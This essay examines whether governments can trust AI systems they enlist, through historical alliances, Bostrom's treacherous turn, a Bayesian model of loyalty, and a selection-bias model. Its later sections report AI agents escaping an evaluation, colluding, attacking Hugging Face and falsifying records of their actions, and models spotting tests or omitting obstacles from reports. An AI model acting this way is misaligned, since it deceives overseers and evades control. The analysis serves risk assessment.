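The study can't establish that the AI caused the decline. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the patients differed somewhat before and after, and that the study didn't report how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of such skill loss only in the Polish study.

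A larger trial then found no lasting loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of an AI. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before and 27.2 per cent after, a difference that chance could easily explain. The less experienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent while they used the AI, and was not significantly different from its starting level after they stopped. Some of them did about two dozen examinations or fewer in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest effect.

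There is even some evidence that an AI can teach. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with an AI later did better on quality measures, though the study covered only six people.

The Polish and Norwegian results may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using the AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that people may perform worse while they are used to the help and recover once it is gone. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, told Scientific American that confirming the phenomenon will take more research.

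If the loss is temporary, a government that wants to withdraw from an AI has mildly good news, provided it can survive the first bad weeks. But the comparison probably understates the loss from enlisting an AI, because these doctors still did every examination themselves, with an assistant pointing things out on the screen. The supply officers in the invented war would have stopped planning convoys altogether.

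### Klarna's changing verdict

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, judged its AI assistant after one month. OpenAI, which supplied the technology, reported that the assistant had held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents with equally satisfied customers. Fortune (2024) reported that Klarna expected a $40 million benefit and that this apparent success seemed to have changed the company's hiring.

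In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company was recruiting people again because its approach had led to "lower quality" (Ivanova, 2025, *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*). He blamed the way Klarna had measured success, saying that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" (PYMNTS, *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*). A company can count conversations and salaries within a month, but needs much longer to find out whether customers are unhappy. Ivanova also cites an IBM survey in which only one in four corporate AI projects delivered the return it had promised.

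Klarna is a popular example of AI failing after early praise, but the May 2025 verdict that it had failed didn't last either. March (2025) recounts in *Klarna Isn't Backing Down from AI in Customer Service* that within weeks Siemiatkowski was clarifying that the company still wanted AI in that role. By February 2026 Klarna had shrunk from about 7,000 employees in 2022 to 3,000. Siemiatkowski credited much of this to AI and expected fewer than 2,000 employees by 2030, according to Entrepreneur's *This Fintech Giant Plans to Cut One-Third of Roles By 2030*. The same month, Klarna reported quarterly revenue up 38 per cent but a loss of $26 million, more than twice what analysts had expected, and its shares fell by 23 per cent. CNA's *Sweden's Klarna swings to loss as fast growth hikes costs* attributes the poor results mainly to processing and funding costs, so they are little evidence of how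 well the AI worked.

Nearly all of these judgements came from Klarna's own management, which was trying to sell the company to investors, but they still show how much the answer can depend on when the question is asked. Klarna could also reverse its decision fairly easily by hiring customer service staff, whereas a state that has let its supply corps dissolve would need years to train another.

### Tlaxcala and Cortés

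A software project or a payments company risks little compared with a government facing conquest, so evidence about bargains people made when they expected to be destroyed has to come from history.

Tlaxcala was a small independent state in central Mexico that the Aztec empire had surrounded and cut off from salt and cotton. In September 1519 Tlaxcala's army fought Hernán Cortés and his few hundred Spaniards, failed to destroy them, and then made them its allies. When the Aztecs drove Cortés out of their capital, Tenochtitlan, the following summer, Tlaxcala took in the survivors. In August 1521, less than two years after the alliance began, the allies captured the city, and Tlaxcala was rid of its main enemy. Kokotajlo estimates that the final assault involved about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors.

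The one early warning came before the siege, when Cortés hanged the Tlaxcalan commander Xicotencatl the Younger for leaving the campaign. Most of the harm took far longer to appear. Kokotajlo writes that the Spanish later betrayed their local allies and took control of the whole region, violating the treaties they had signed.

Spain treated Tlaxcala better than that suggests. In 1535 the Spanish crown gave it a coat of arms and promised never to hand it to a private lord. It kept its own council, and its nobles could ride horses and carry swords, which Spain forbade to most Indigenous people. Four hundred Tlaxcalan families agreed in 1591 to settle the northern frontier in return for noble status and tax exemption. But Tlaxcala also paid the crown tribute in maize, and by the 1560s its leaders were petitioning the king to honour promises they said Cortés had made.

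Historians read this record differently. Charles Gibson, in *Tlaxcala in the Sixteenth Century* (1952), describes some good decades under Spanish rule, followed by a decline towards the end of the century. Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), puts more weight on what the Indigenous allies wanted. On that view, the Tlaxcalans were fighting their own war, and the Spaniards were useful to them.

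It is also hard to say how much of the later harm the alliance caused. Smallpox and the other epidemics would have reached Tlaxcala anyway, and other Spaniards very likely would have too. Tlaxcala beat its enemy but lost its independence, so the alliance's early success did not last. Even so, a Tlaxcalan noble in 1550 could reasonably have argued that refusing Cortés would have been worse.

### Wu Sangui and the Manchus

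In the spring of 1644 Wu Sangui commanded the army that guarded Shanhai Pass, where the Great Wall of China meets the sea, against the Manchus to the north-east. Then a rebel army under Li Zicheng took Beijing, and the last Ming emperor to rule there killed himself. Caught between two enemies, Wu let the Manchus through. They and Wu's troops defeated Li in late May, and the Manchus entered Beijing in early June.

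Anyone who had hoped to restore the Ming could see almost at once that the bargain had failed, because the Manchus kept the throne for their own dynasty, the Qing, which ruled until 1912. For Wu, the bargain went well for 29 years. The Qing made him a prince and let him run the south-west with his own army, and in 1662 he put the last serious Ming claimant to death. In 1673 the young Kangxi emperor moved to take back Wu's lands, and Wu rebelled. He died in 1678, and the Qing crushed the remains of his revolt three years later.

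If an outsider had asked in 1650 whether the alliance had worked, Wu would have said yes and the Ming loyalists in the south would have said no. Similarly, a leader who enlists an AI may live comfortably for decades in a state that no longer governs itself, and onlookers are likely to ask that leader whether the decision worked.

The Manchus are also an imperfect example of treachery, because they rewarded Wu generously for most of his life and he attacked first. His independence depended on a promise that the Manchus, as the stronger ally, could withdraw whenever they liked, and they eventually withdrew it.

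### Cortés as a precedent for AI takeover

Kokotajlo groups Cortés with Francisco Pizarro, who conquered the Inca empire, and Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. All three were badly outnumbered, and their technology was better than their enemies', but not overwhelmingly so. Kokotajlo thinks they won largely through diplomacy, by joining local quarrels and emerging in control. He concludes that an AI might take over the world without miraculous inventions. He imagines a war in which people with AI advisers defeat people without them, and the advisers end up in charge.

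Several readers, including Matthew Barnett, objected that disease mostly explained the conquests. Smallpox killed huge numbers of people in Mexico and Peru, and it had helped start a civil war among the Incas before Pizarro arrived. If so, the conquests are weak evidence of what a small force can do to a healthy society. Kokotajlo at first accepted the qualification that his conclusion held at least "in times of chaos & disruption", but he withdrew the qualification after reading three long histories of the subject.

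Albuquerque succeeded without the help of an epidemic, and even if disease had killed nine-tenths of the Aztecs and Incas, the survivors would still have vastly outnumbered the Spaniards. Critics reply that Albuquerque took ports rather than empires, and that a society which loses most of its people and its chain of command loses far more than nine-tenths of its strength. The critics seem to have the stronger argument on Mexico and Peru.

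The dispute matters less for enlistment than for AI takeover in general, because a faction that enlists an untrusted AI is already in a time of chaos and disruption. Even the qualified form of Kokotajlo's claim would therefore apply to it.

### Allies that stayed loyal

Cortés and the Manchus are famous partly because their alliances ended in conquest. It would be inconsistent to object that onlookers see only the successes and then use a few famous disasters to prove that outside help is dangerous.

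Kokotajlo anticipated a version of this objection. He replied that three such conquerors from one small region in one short period can't be a coincidence, and that the conquistadors didn't have a long list of failures against empires. He also says that he had never heard of Albuquerque until he predicted that a third case must exist and went looking for it. That successful prediction is some evidence, but he was looking for a conqueror, and failures are easy to find too. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom the governor of Cuba had sent to arrest Cortés, landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and four of them survived. In any case, this defence concerns how often small forces win and doesn't address how often outsiders turn on the people who invited them.

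Many who called in a powerful ally were not harmed by it later. In 988 the Byzantine emperor Basil II was losing a civil war and asked Vladimir of Kiev for help, although fleets from Kiev had attacked Constantinople in the past. About 6,000 warriors came and helped Basil beat the rebels the next year. They became the core of the Varangian Guard, which protected his successors for two centuries. The American rebels allied with the French monarchy in 1778. French troops and ships helped them win at Yorktown in 1781 and then went home. The late cost fell on France, whose war debts helped to bring on its own revolution.

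Another Byzantine emperor was less fortunate. In 1303 he hired the Catalan Company, a band of Spanish mercenaries, to fight the Turks. The company won battles for him, but its leader was murdered at the court of the emperor's son, and within two years of being hired it was plundering the emperor's provinces.

These cases are also famous, so counting them wouldn't give a rate of betrayal. A fair count would have to cover every time a losing side invited in a stronger or more dangerous ally, including the many cases that only specialists remember.

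The cases are more useful for showing what makes betrayal possible. The Varangians were a few thousand men paid by the emperor in an empire of millions. The French had their own country across an ocean. The Manchus had a state, an army and a claim to the throne, and Cortés kept receiving reinforcements. An AI that runs a government's networks, money and supplies would control far more of that government than the Varangians controlled of Byzantium. Its users can't check whether it would use that control to betray them.

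It takes as long to learn that a guard is loyal as to learn that he is treacherous. After the battles of 989, Basil had good evidence that his new guards could fight, but only a year's evidence that they would stay loyal.

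## Why a disloyal AI would serve well at first

An AI that understands its situation could work out who is judging it and for how long, and behave well until they have finished. A drug's harm can also take ten years to appear, but its timing doesn't depend on when the trial ends, so researchers who follow the patients for long enough will find it. Basil's guards could have planned to wait as the AI might, but several thousand men would have had trouble keeping such a plan secret for years.

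Nobody has caught an AI doing this to a government. The reasons for taking the possibility seriously are a philosophical argument from 2014, some arithmetic with invented numbers, and the behaviour of AI models in tests and in real use in 2025 and 2026.

### Bostrom's treacherous turn

In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagines a public that draws the wrong conclusion from accurate data. AI systems drive trains, cars and military vehicles, and now and then one of them kills someone. Investigators trace the accidents to the AI's bad judgement. Some people call for tighter regulation and others for smarter systems. The industry builds smarter systems, and accidents become rarer. People conclude that the smarter an AI is, the safer it is, which is true of every system they have seen. Then a laboratory develops an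 AI with general intelligence and tests it in a closed environment, where it behaves better as it gets smarter. The researchers let it out, with disastrous results.

The trend in this story is real, since nobody hides an accident or loses a record. But the trend reverses once an AI is smart enough to see that behaving well now will bring it more power later. Even a minister who corrected perfectly for missing failures would therefore draw the wrong conclusion.

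According to Alignment Forum's *Treacherous Turn*, a weak AI has reason to cooperate because it can get more by trading with people than by fighting them, and because its operators can shut it down or change its goals if it seems hostile. Once it is strong enough to take what it wants and stop its operators from intervening, those reasons no longer apply.

Enlisting a disloyal AI could make it turn on the faction sooner, because the faction gives it the strength to do so. After the AI helps to win the battle in the hypothetical civil war, a grateful government will probably put it in charge of more. The early win that impresses onlookers also brings the AI closer to no longer needing the government.

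A disloyal AI doesn't have to lie while it is weak. Bostrom describes an AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. At first, it does that best by giving helpful answers and making money. Later it becomes clever enough to realise that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. A wartime equivalent might be an AI trained to keep fuel depots full. While the army is short of fuel, the AI has to find some. Once it controls the depots, it could refuse to let anyone take fuel out. The AI would not have been deceiving anyone during the war, so an engineer who questioned it then would have found no sign of deception.

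Even a visible failure could mislead people. Bostrom suggests that an AI might not mind being shut down if it expected its makers to build a successor with similar goals. It could malfunction in a way that makes the engineers think they have learned something important, so that they trust the next system more. This is very speculative, and Bostrom offers it partly as a warning that nobody can anticipate every strategy open to an AI much better at strategy than people.

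### What six months of good service can show

A good record is evidence of loyalty only if a loyal AI is more likely to produce it than a disloyal one.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a government initially thinks its AI is equally likely to be loyal or disloyal. A loyal AI, which may still make honest mistakes, has a 95 per cent chance of serving well for six months. A patient disloyal AI, which is waiting until it is stronger, has the same chance. A clumsy disloyal AI, which tries to gain power too early or tells lies that people can check, has a 40 per cent chance.

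Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, gives the chance that an AI with a good record is loyal:

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × d)

Let d be the chance that a disloyal AI serves well for six months. If all disloyal AIs are patient, d is 0.95 and the chance that an AI that has served well for six months is loyal is 50 per cent, so the government has learned nothing about its loyalty. If they are all clumsy, d is 0.40 and the chance of loyalty rises to 70 per cent. If half are patient and half clumsy, d is 0.675 and the chance is 58 per cent.

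The table follows 1,600 AIs through the mixed case, assuming that the second six months carry the same risks as the first.

| | At the start | Good record after 6 months | Good record after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal | 800 | 760 | 722 |
| Patient and disloyal | 400 | 380 | 361 |
| Clumsy and disloyal | 400 | 160 | 64 |
| Loyal AIs as a share of all | 50% | 58% | 63% |
| Patient AIs as a share of the disloyal | 50% | 70% | 85% |

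If governments remove every AI that serves badly, they will remove 240 of the 400 clumsy disloyal AIs in the first six months, but only 20 of the patient ones. The patient ones will then make up 70 per cent of the disloyal AIs still in service. A government whose AI has passed this screening is less likely than before to have a disloyal AI, but slightly more likely to have a patient one (29 per cent, up from 25). More time helps very little as long as the patient AIs keep waiting. They are removed no faster than the loyal ones, so the share of loyal AIs can never rise above 67 per cent.

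A bad record is much stronger evidence than a good one. Of the 300 AIs that fail in the first six months, 260 are disloyal. A failure should therefore raise the government's estimate of the chance that its AI is disloyal from 50 to 87 per cent, while a success should lower it only to 42 per cent. Onlookers would learn most from the failures but are least likely to hear about them.

### Ten governments, one model

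One government's good record with an AI proves little, and ten such records can add less than a minister might expect. Only a few companies make the most capable models, so ten governments could easily end up with copies of the same one, and their records would then be ten observations of a single AI's character.

Ten separate trials will almost certainly expose that AI if it is clumsy, unless the copies slip up only in the same rare circumstances. If it is patient, its ten good records will look just like those of a loyal model. With the numbers above, the estimated probability that it is loyal stops rising at 67 per cent, even with good records from a hundred more governments.

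Governments that all use copies of one AI could also lose the warning that a mixture of AIs might provide. Suppose ten unrelated AIs are all disloyal, and each turns on its government at a random time in the next five years. On average, the first would turn after about five and a half months, and the other nine governments could learn from it. Ten copies of one AI might instead wait for the same event, such as the day when most of the world's armies depend on them. If they all turned on that day, no government would have an earlier case to learn from.

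In practice, copies would behave differently because each would have different instructions and a different history with its users. One might misjudge the moment and act alone. But acting early would endanger the plans of all the other copies, which gives a patient model a reason to wait.

Buying AIs from different companies would probably help, though less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer substantially more often if they shared a developer or a base architecture, or if both were highly accurate, so models seem to be converging on the same mistakes as they improve.

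*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from three companies, on 568 questions. On average, the correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together. For people, it is usually between 0.1 and 0.3. Leaving out questions whose answers might have leaked into the training data made almost no difference.

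A standard formula measures this loss of independence. If n forecasters are equally accurate and their errors have correlation r, their average forecast is as good as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent forecasters. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are therefore equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, compared with about 2.1 for three people with a correlation of 0.2.

These are factual errors, and two AIs can misjudge an election in the same way without sharing any goals. GPT-4o is also an old model. The results are more relevant to a ministry that hopes to have one company's AI check another's, since the second AI would probably miss some of the same things.

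### Goertzel's objection

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel doubts that patient disloyal AIs will be common. In a review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Goertzel (2015) grants that nobody can rule out a treacherous turn but sees no reason to think it especially likely. He argues that people will build and teach these AIs, so their goals will not be a random draw from all possible goals. He proposes looking for treacherous turns in weaker AIs to find out what conditions produce them.

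He developed the argument in an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. Human values are complicated and depend on one another, and a web of lies quickly becomes hard to maintain, so an AI with limited resources would find it much easier to acquire those values than to fake them. Similarly, people who live in a foreign culture very often come to adopt it sincerely. On this view, an AI that did try to fake its values would probably give itself away while it was still too weak to do much damage. The Alignment Forum's entry calls this outcome the "sordid stumble".

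If Goertzel is right, most disloyal AIs belong in the clumsy row of the table, so six months of good service is real evidence of loyalty.

Goertzel states the conditions on his argument. The AI's teachers must be thorough and consistent, and must teach it through real dealings with people. The AI must also have little computing power beyond what it needs for their requests. In *Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like Value Systems*, the journal version of the essay, he calls his theses "far from definitively proven". A government that enlists an AI in a crisis will not meet the teaching conditions, because it will have taught the AI nothing, and it may well exceed the limit on computing power by giving the AI a data centre.

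The AI would also have much less to fake than Goertzel assumes. The government wants fuel at the front and does not ask for a complete set of human values. Seeming loyal in supply work for six months is far easier than passing for a good person in every situation. A disloyal AI may even want the government to win the war, because it would lose its position in a defeat. In that case, it would have very little to lie about until the war ended.

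The Alignment Forum's entry adds a reason to doubt that training will produce the right values. Many tasks reward an AI for being more capable, but relatively few reward it for having exactly the goals people have.

### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own. Some of the agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face's security alarms went off, and by 22 July OpenAI had acknowledged that the agents came from one of its evaluations.

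OpenAI then let three outside researchers examine what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published by the evaluation organisation METR, found that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages since 8 July, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. Many had received impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for a way to cheat. On 11 July they began the attack on Hugging Face, which about 700 of them joined. They seem mainly to have wanted to learn how the scoring worked, and they recognised that the attack was outside their task. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts the researchers evaluated, agents had falsified small parts of the record of their own actions.

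Much of this supports Goertzel. The agents gave themselves away within days, over a test score, and left more than 70,000 messages and files for investigators to read. An AI waiting for a chance to seize power would have avoided all of that.

Less reassuringly, the agents tampered with their records because they expected the scorer to read them and check for cheating. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had not set up any such check. Some agents also risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments to get information for the others. This makes Bostrom's scenario, in which an AI accepts its own shutdown for the sake of a successor, seem a little less far-fetched. At least one agent, though, judged the attack malicious and stayed out of it.

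Even clumsy misbehaviour can go on for some time. According to Redwood Research, where Greenblatt works, OpenAI has since said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and that their intrusion into OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July. The outside investigation covered neither. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. The researchers had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

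CNA's *OpenAI launches new Astra model amid growing scrutiny over agents' safety* mentions incidents at Anthropic similar to the July attack. But investigators can study only the agents someone has noticed, so these cases can't show how many patient AIs exist, or whether any do.

OpenAI paused much of its model development for two weeks to strengthen its defences, according to CNA's *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails*. A government whose army gets its fuel through an AI could not pause its use of that AI during a siege.

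### Models that recognise tests

An AI that wants to behave well only while people are judging it has to be able to tell when they are. Current models often can. In September 2025 Anthropic and two outside evaluators found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised many safety tests and generally behaved unusually well when it did, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*. In about 13 per cent of cases it openly objected or refused to go on. When researchers suppressed this recognition inside the model, it sometimes misbehaved more, though still no more than earlier Claude models. Anthropic suspected that the model behaved better for an innocent reason, that noticing a test reminded it of its principles.

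More realistic tests are harder for an AI to recognise. Digital Today reported in June 2026 that GPT-5.2 identified OpenAI's older tests as tests more than 99 per cent of the time, but did this far less often when OpenAI recreated the conditions of real use.

It is hard to measure how often a model notices that it is being tested, because researchers mostly count how often it mentions a test in its written reasoning. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned a test in 16 per cent of samples, compared with 43 per cent for a version of GPT-5.5, according to Forkast. Sol may have noticed fewer tests, or it may have noticed just as many and mentioned fewer. Sol was also involved in the July attack, though Redwood Research puts its share of the activity at only about 5 per cent.

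Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, came out in September with excellent test results. OpenAI had built a test, based on the July attack, of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would exceed its permissions. Sol did so 48 per cent of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

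As in Bostrom's story, the smarter model had the better record. But Apollo found that Astra mentioned being in a test much more often than Sol had. According to Transformer, Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence of whether it was aligned. OpenAI also warns in its system card that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable, and that Astra is less likely than Sol to write down incriminating reasoning. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters at the launch that "progress in intelligence does not guarantee progress in alignment".

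Tests still catch some bad models. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but cancelled the release after the model more often misrepresented its actions and did things users had not authorised. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* relays this from The Wall Street Journal, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirms that the company held the model back. Goertzel would expect early, visible failures like this one. OpenAI planned to train the underlying model further, which might remove the fault or teach the model not to show it during tests. Rerunning the same tests would not reveal which had happened.

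GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. OpenAI's system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but showed more signs of knowing it was being tested. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading over time, so he takes a steady score as a sign that alignment is getting worse. The new model was also more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its own work. An enlisted AI with that habit could leave a lost convoy out of the minister's morning summary without any disloyal purpose.

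None of this shows that these models are disloyal, since a loyal AI could recognise a test too. But being able to recognise tests makes a good record weaker evidence of loyalty. Suppose the clumsy AI in the earlier example learns to notice half of the occasions when someone would catch it, and behaves well on those. Its chance of a good record rises from 40 to 70 per cent. If all disloyal AIs are like this, six months of good service raises the estimate of loyalty to only 58 per cent, instead of 70. An AI that noticed nearly every such occasion would count as patient rather than clumsy.

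Goertzel therefore seems to be right about many of the failures seen so far, but his argument will probably be less reassuring as models get better at noticing who is watching. Even without spotting an artificial test, an enlisted AI could see in the first months of the war that the government still had its old supply officers and could go back to using them, and it could also see when they had left.

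## How a biased record spreads enlistment: a model

Every faction that copies an earlier enlistment gives the next onlooker another case to judge. If the cases that go well are more likely to become known, one onlooker's mistake helps produce the evidence that misleads the next. The error might fade as failures accumulate, or it might keep growing. Mathematical models can show which conditions lead to each result, but not whether real factions would behave this way. All the numbers applied to enlistment in this section are invented.

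### Choosing in sequence

*Moonshots, investment booms, and selection bias in the transmission of cultural traits* (Hirshleifer and Plotkin, 2021) models companies that decide one after another whether to take on a risky project. Denrell had already shown that risky practices look better when failed firms disappear. Hirshleifer and Plotkin added that each misled company then becomes an example for others.

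In the enlistment version, factions in crisis take turns choosing whether to enlist an AI. A faction that refuses gets 0, while one that enlists gets 1.5 if the attempt succeeds and loses 1 if it fails. Enlistment is either a good practice or a bad one, and nobody knows which. Each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, here 0.7, if the practice is good and 1 − *p*, or 0.3, if it is bad. The two possibilities start out equally likely.

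A good practice is therefore worth 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 = 0.75 per attempt on average, and a bad one is worth 0.3 × 1.5 − 0.7 = −0.25. The first faction has no examples to learn from, so it expects the average of the two, 0.25, and enlists.

Later factions update their beliefs by Bayes' theorem. A success is 7/3 times as likely under a good practice as under a bad one, so each success they hear about multiplies the odds that the practice is good by 7/3, and each failure multiplies them by 3/7. A success and a failure cancel out, so only the difference between the two counts matters. If *d* is the number of known successes minus the number of known failures, the odds are (7/3)^*d*.

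After a single failure, the chance that the practice is good falls to 30 per cent. Enlisting is still worth 0.05 on average, so the next faction enlists. When known failures outnumber known successes by two, the chance falls to about 16 per cent, enlisting is worth about −0.09, and the next faction refuses. Because refusing adds nothing to the record, every later faction faces the same evidence and refuses too.

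In this model, belief moves like the fortune of a gambler who starts with two coins, wins one with each known success and loses one with each known failure. This is called a random walk. Going broke corresponds to the practice ending. If the chance of winning each round is *u*, and *u* is no more than one half, the gambler is certain to go broke eventually. If *u* is greater than one half, the chance of ever going broke is ((1 − *u*)/*u*)². The exponent is 2 because the gambler starts with two coins.

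When enlistment is bad and onlookers see every outcome, *u* is 0.3. The practice is certain to end, after five enlistments on average.

### How a bad practice can last forever

Suppose that onlookers are β times as likely to hear about a success as about a failure, where β is called the upside salience. If they hear about 90 per cent of successes and 30 per cent of failures, as in the first row of the earlier table of reporting rates, β is 3. Hirshleifer and Plotkin also assume selection neglect, which means that every faction treats the cases it has heard about as the only ones.

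Under a bad practice, the chance that the next known case is a success becomes

*u* = β(1 − *p*) / (β(1 − *p*) + *p*).

This exceeds one half whenever β is greater than *p*/(1 − *p*), which is 2.33 when *p* is 0.7. With β at 3, onlookers hear of nine successes for every seven failures, although 70 per cent of attempts fail. The chance that factions ever give up the bad practice is (7/9)², or about 60 per cent. Otherwise they go on enlisting AIs forever, losing an average of 0.25 each time.

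The practice can last forever only in the mathematical model. A real practice might end because the wars ended or a government banned it. The model implies that the outcomes onlookers hear about may never be enough to stop it.

A bias below the cutoff still does harm. If β is 2, the practice is certain to end, but only after an average of 26 known outcomes, compared with five with no bias. If onlookers hear about 90 per cent of successes and 45 per cent of failures, those 26 outcomes represent about 44 enlistments, of which about 31 fail. At a β of 2.3, just under the cutoff, the average rises to nearly 280 known outcomes.

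The cutoff is lower when luck matters more. If *p* is 0.9, a good practice nearly always succeeds and a bad one nearly always fails, so onlookers would have to see successes nine times as often as failures before a bad practice could last forever. If *p* is 0.6, a ratio of 1.5 is enough. The outcome of a war depends on weather, money and allies as well as on who runs the supply network, so a fairly modest bias could let enlistment last even if it is a bad practice.

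Hirshleifer and Plotkin expect β to be close to 1 for a famous company such as Ford, whose failures make the news, and much higher for small start-ups, which often fail unnoticed. Similarly, the world would probably notice if a major power's enlistment of an AI failed, but a militia in a collapsing state could lose everything to its AI without anyone abroad hearing that it had one.

These results depend on selection neglect. An onlooker who knows that a faction enlisted an AI, but never hears what happened, ought to become more pessimistic. With reporting rates of 90 and 30 per cent, silence follows 52 per cent of enlistments under a bad practice and 28 per cent under a good one, so it is almost as bad a sign as a known failure. But when the enlistment is secret, onlookers don't know that an outcome is missing. *Social Learning with Selective Sampling* (2026) proves that rational learners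 can correct for selective observation in some conditions, though even tiny mistakes about how cases reach them can leave them permanently wrong.

The model also fits some real behaviour, such as waves of company mergers and stock market flotations. Hirshleifer and Plotkin acknowledge that these waves have other possible explanations, and they did not test their model against data.

### Adding late costs

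Companies in Hirshleifer and Plotkin's model learn at once how a project turned out. This reference extends the model by adding a delay. Suppose half of the enlistments that will eventually fail look like wins when onlookers judge them. Under a bad practice, 30 per cent of enlistments are lasting successes, 35 per cent are early wins that later go wrong, and 35 per cent fail early. Onlookers who see every case would count 65 per cent as successes. These are the same proportions as in the earlier example of 200 enlistments.

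The chance that the next case looks like a success is now 0.65, even though nobody is hiding anything. The chance that factions eventually give up the bad practice is (0.35/0.65)², or 29 per cent, so they continue it forever 71 per cent of the time. If β is also 3, the next known case looks like a success 85 per cent of the time, and the chance that the bad practice lasts forever rises to 97 per cent.

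| What onlookers see | Known cases that look like successes, if the practice is bad | Chance that a bad practice lasts forever | Chance that a good practice lasts forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every outcome, at once | 30% | 0% | 82% |
| Successes three times as often as failures | 56% | 40% | 98% |
| Every case, but half the failures look like wins | 65% | 71% | 97% |
| Both biases | 85% | 97% | 99.7% |

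The last column shows a benefit of bias. Even with perfect information, factions abandon a good practice 18 per cent of the time, because a few early failures discourage everyone from trying it again. Rosy reporting prevents most of those mistakes, but it does so by keeping nearly every practice going, including bad ones. Factions eventually settle on the right choice 91 per cent of the time with perfect information, but only 51 per cent of the time with both biases, barely better than chance.

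A faction that understood the delay would multiply the odds that the practice is good by only 1.3 after an early win, not by 2.33, because early wins occur in 85 per cent of enlistments under a good practice and 65 per cent under a bad one. It would still multiply the odds by 3/7 after an early failure, so it would need more than three early wins to make up for one early failure.

### When the late failures come out

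The figures of 71 and 97 per cent assume that later factions never hear about late failures. If they do, each early win that goes wrong changes from a known success to a known failure, which lowers *d* by two.

Suppose onlookers see every case, and each late failure becomes public after 20 more factions have decided. On average, *d* rises to 6 over the first 20 enlistments. Then the late failures start to become public. Each new enlistment still raises *d* by 0.3 on average, but corrections to old cases lower it by 0.7, so it falls by 0.4 each time. After about 20 more enlistments it reaches −2 and the practice ends. By then about 40 factions have tried it, compared with five if all the failures had become public immediately. With a delay of 100 decisions, the number is about 180.

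The delay is counted in decisions, not time, so publicity about late failures gives the least protection to factions that decide during a rapid boom.

Onlookers may also not hear about some celebrated wins that later go wrong. If they see every early result, a bad practice is certain to end only when they hear about at least 43 per cent of these late failures. If β is 3 for the early results, the threshold rises to 76 per cent.

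### Why ruin lengthens the boom

The payoffs in the model are relative to the result of refusing. A government gambling for resurrection has little to lose, so its gain from success is larger relative to its loss from failure.

If success is worth 2 and failure still loses 1, factions will continue until known failures outnumber known successes by three, one more than before. With β at 3, this raises the chance that a bad practice lasts forever from 40 to 53 per cent. If success is worth 2.3, they continue until the difference is six, and the chance rises to 78 per cent. Hirshleifer and Plotkin add that rare, very large successes attract more attention, so the conditions that make factions persistent probably also raise β.

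Above 2.33, a faction will enlist an AI even if it is certain that the practice is bad, because it values a 30 per cent chance of being saved more than avoiding the likely loss. Improving the record would therefore not change its decision.

Such factions could also mislead more cautious ones. In the original model, a refusal ends the practice because nobody produces new evidence. If some desperate factions enlist AIs regardless of the record, they keep producing evidence. When β is above the cutoff, that evidence leans towards success and is certain to eventually lead the cautious factions back to the bad practice. With accurate reporting, the desperate factions' losses would instead confirm that the cautious ones were right to refuse.

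### When careful actors mislead the rest

Onlookers can become too optimistic even if nobody hides a failure. Jehiel (2018), in *Investment Strategy and Selection Bias*, studied investors who see every project that someone carried out, but none that everyone turned down. Each investor forms an impression of a new project, looks up past projects that give the same impression, and invests if those did well on average.

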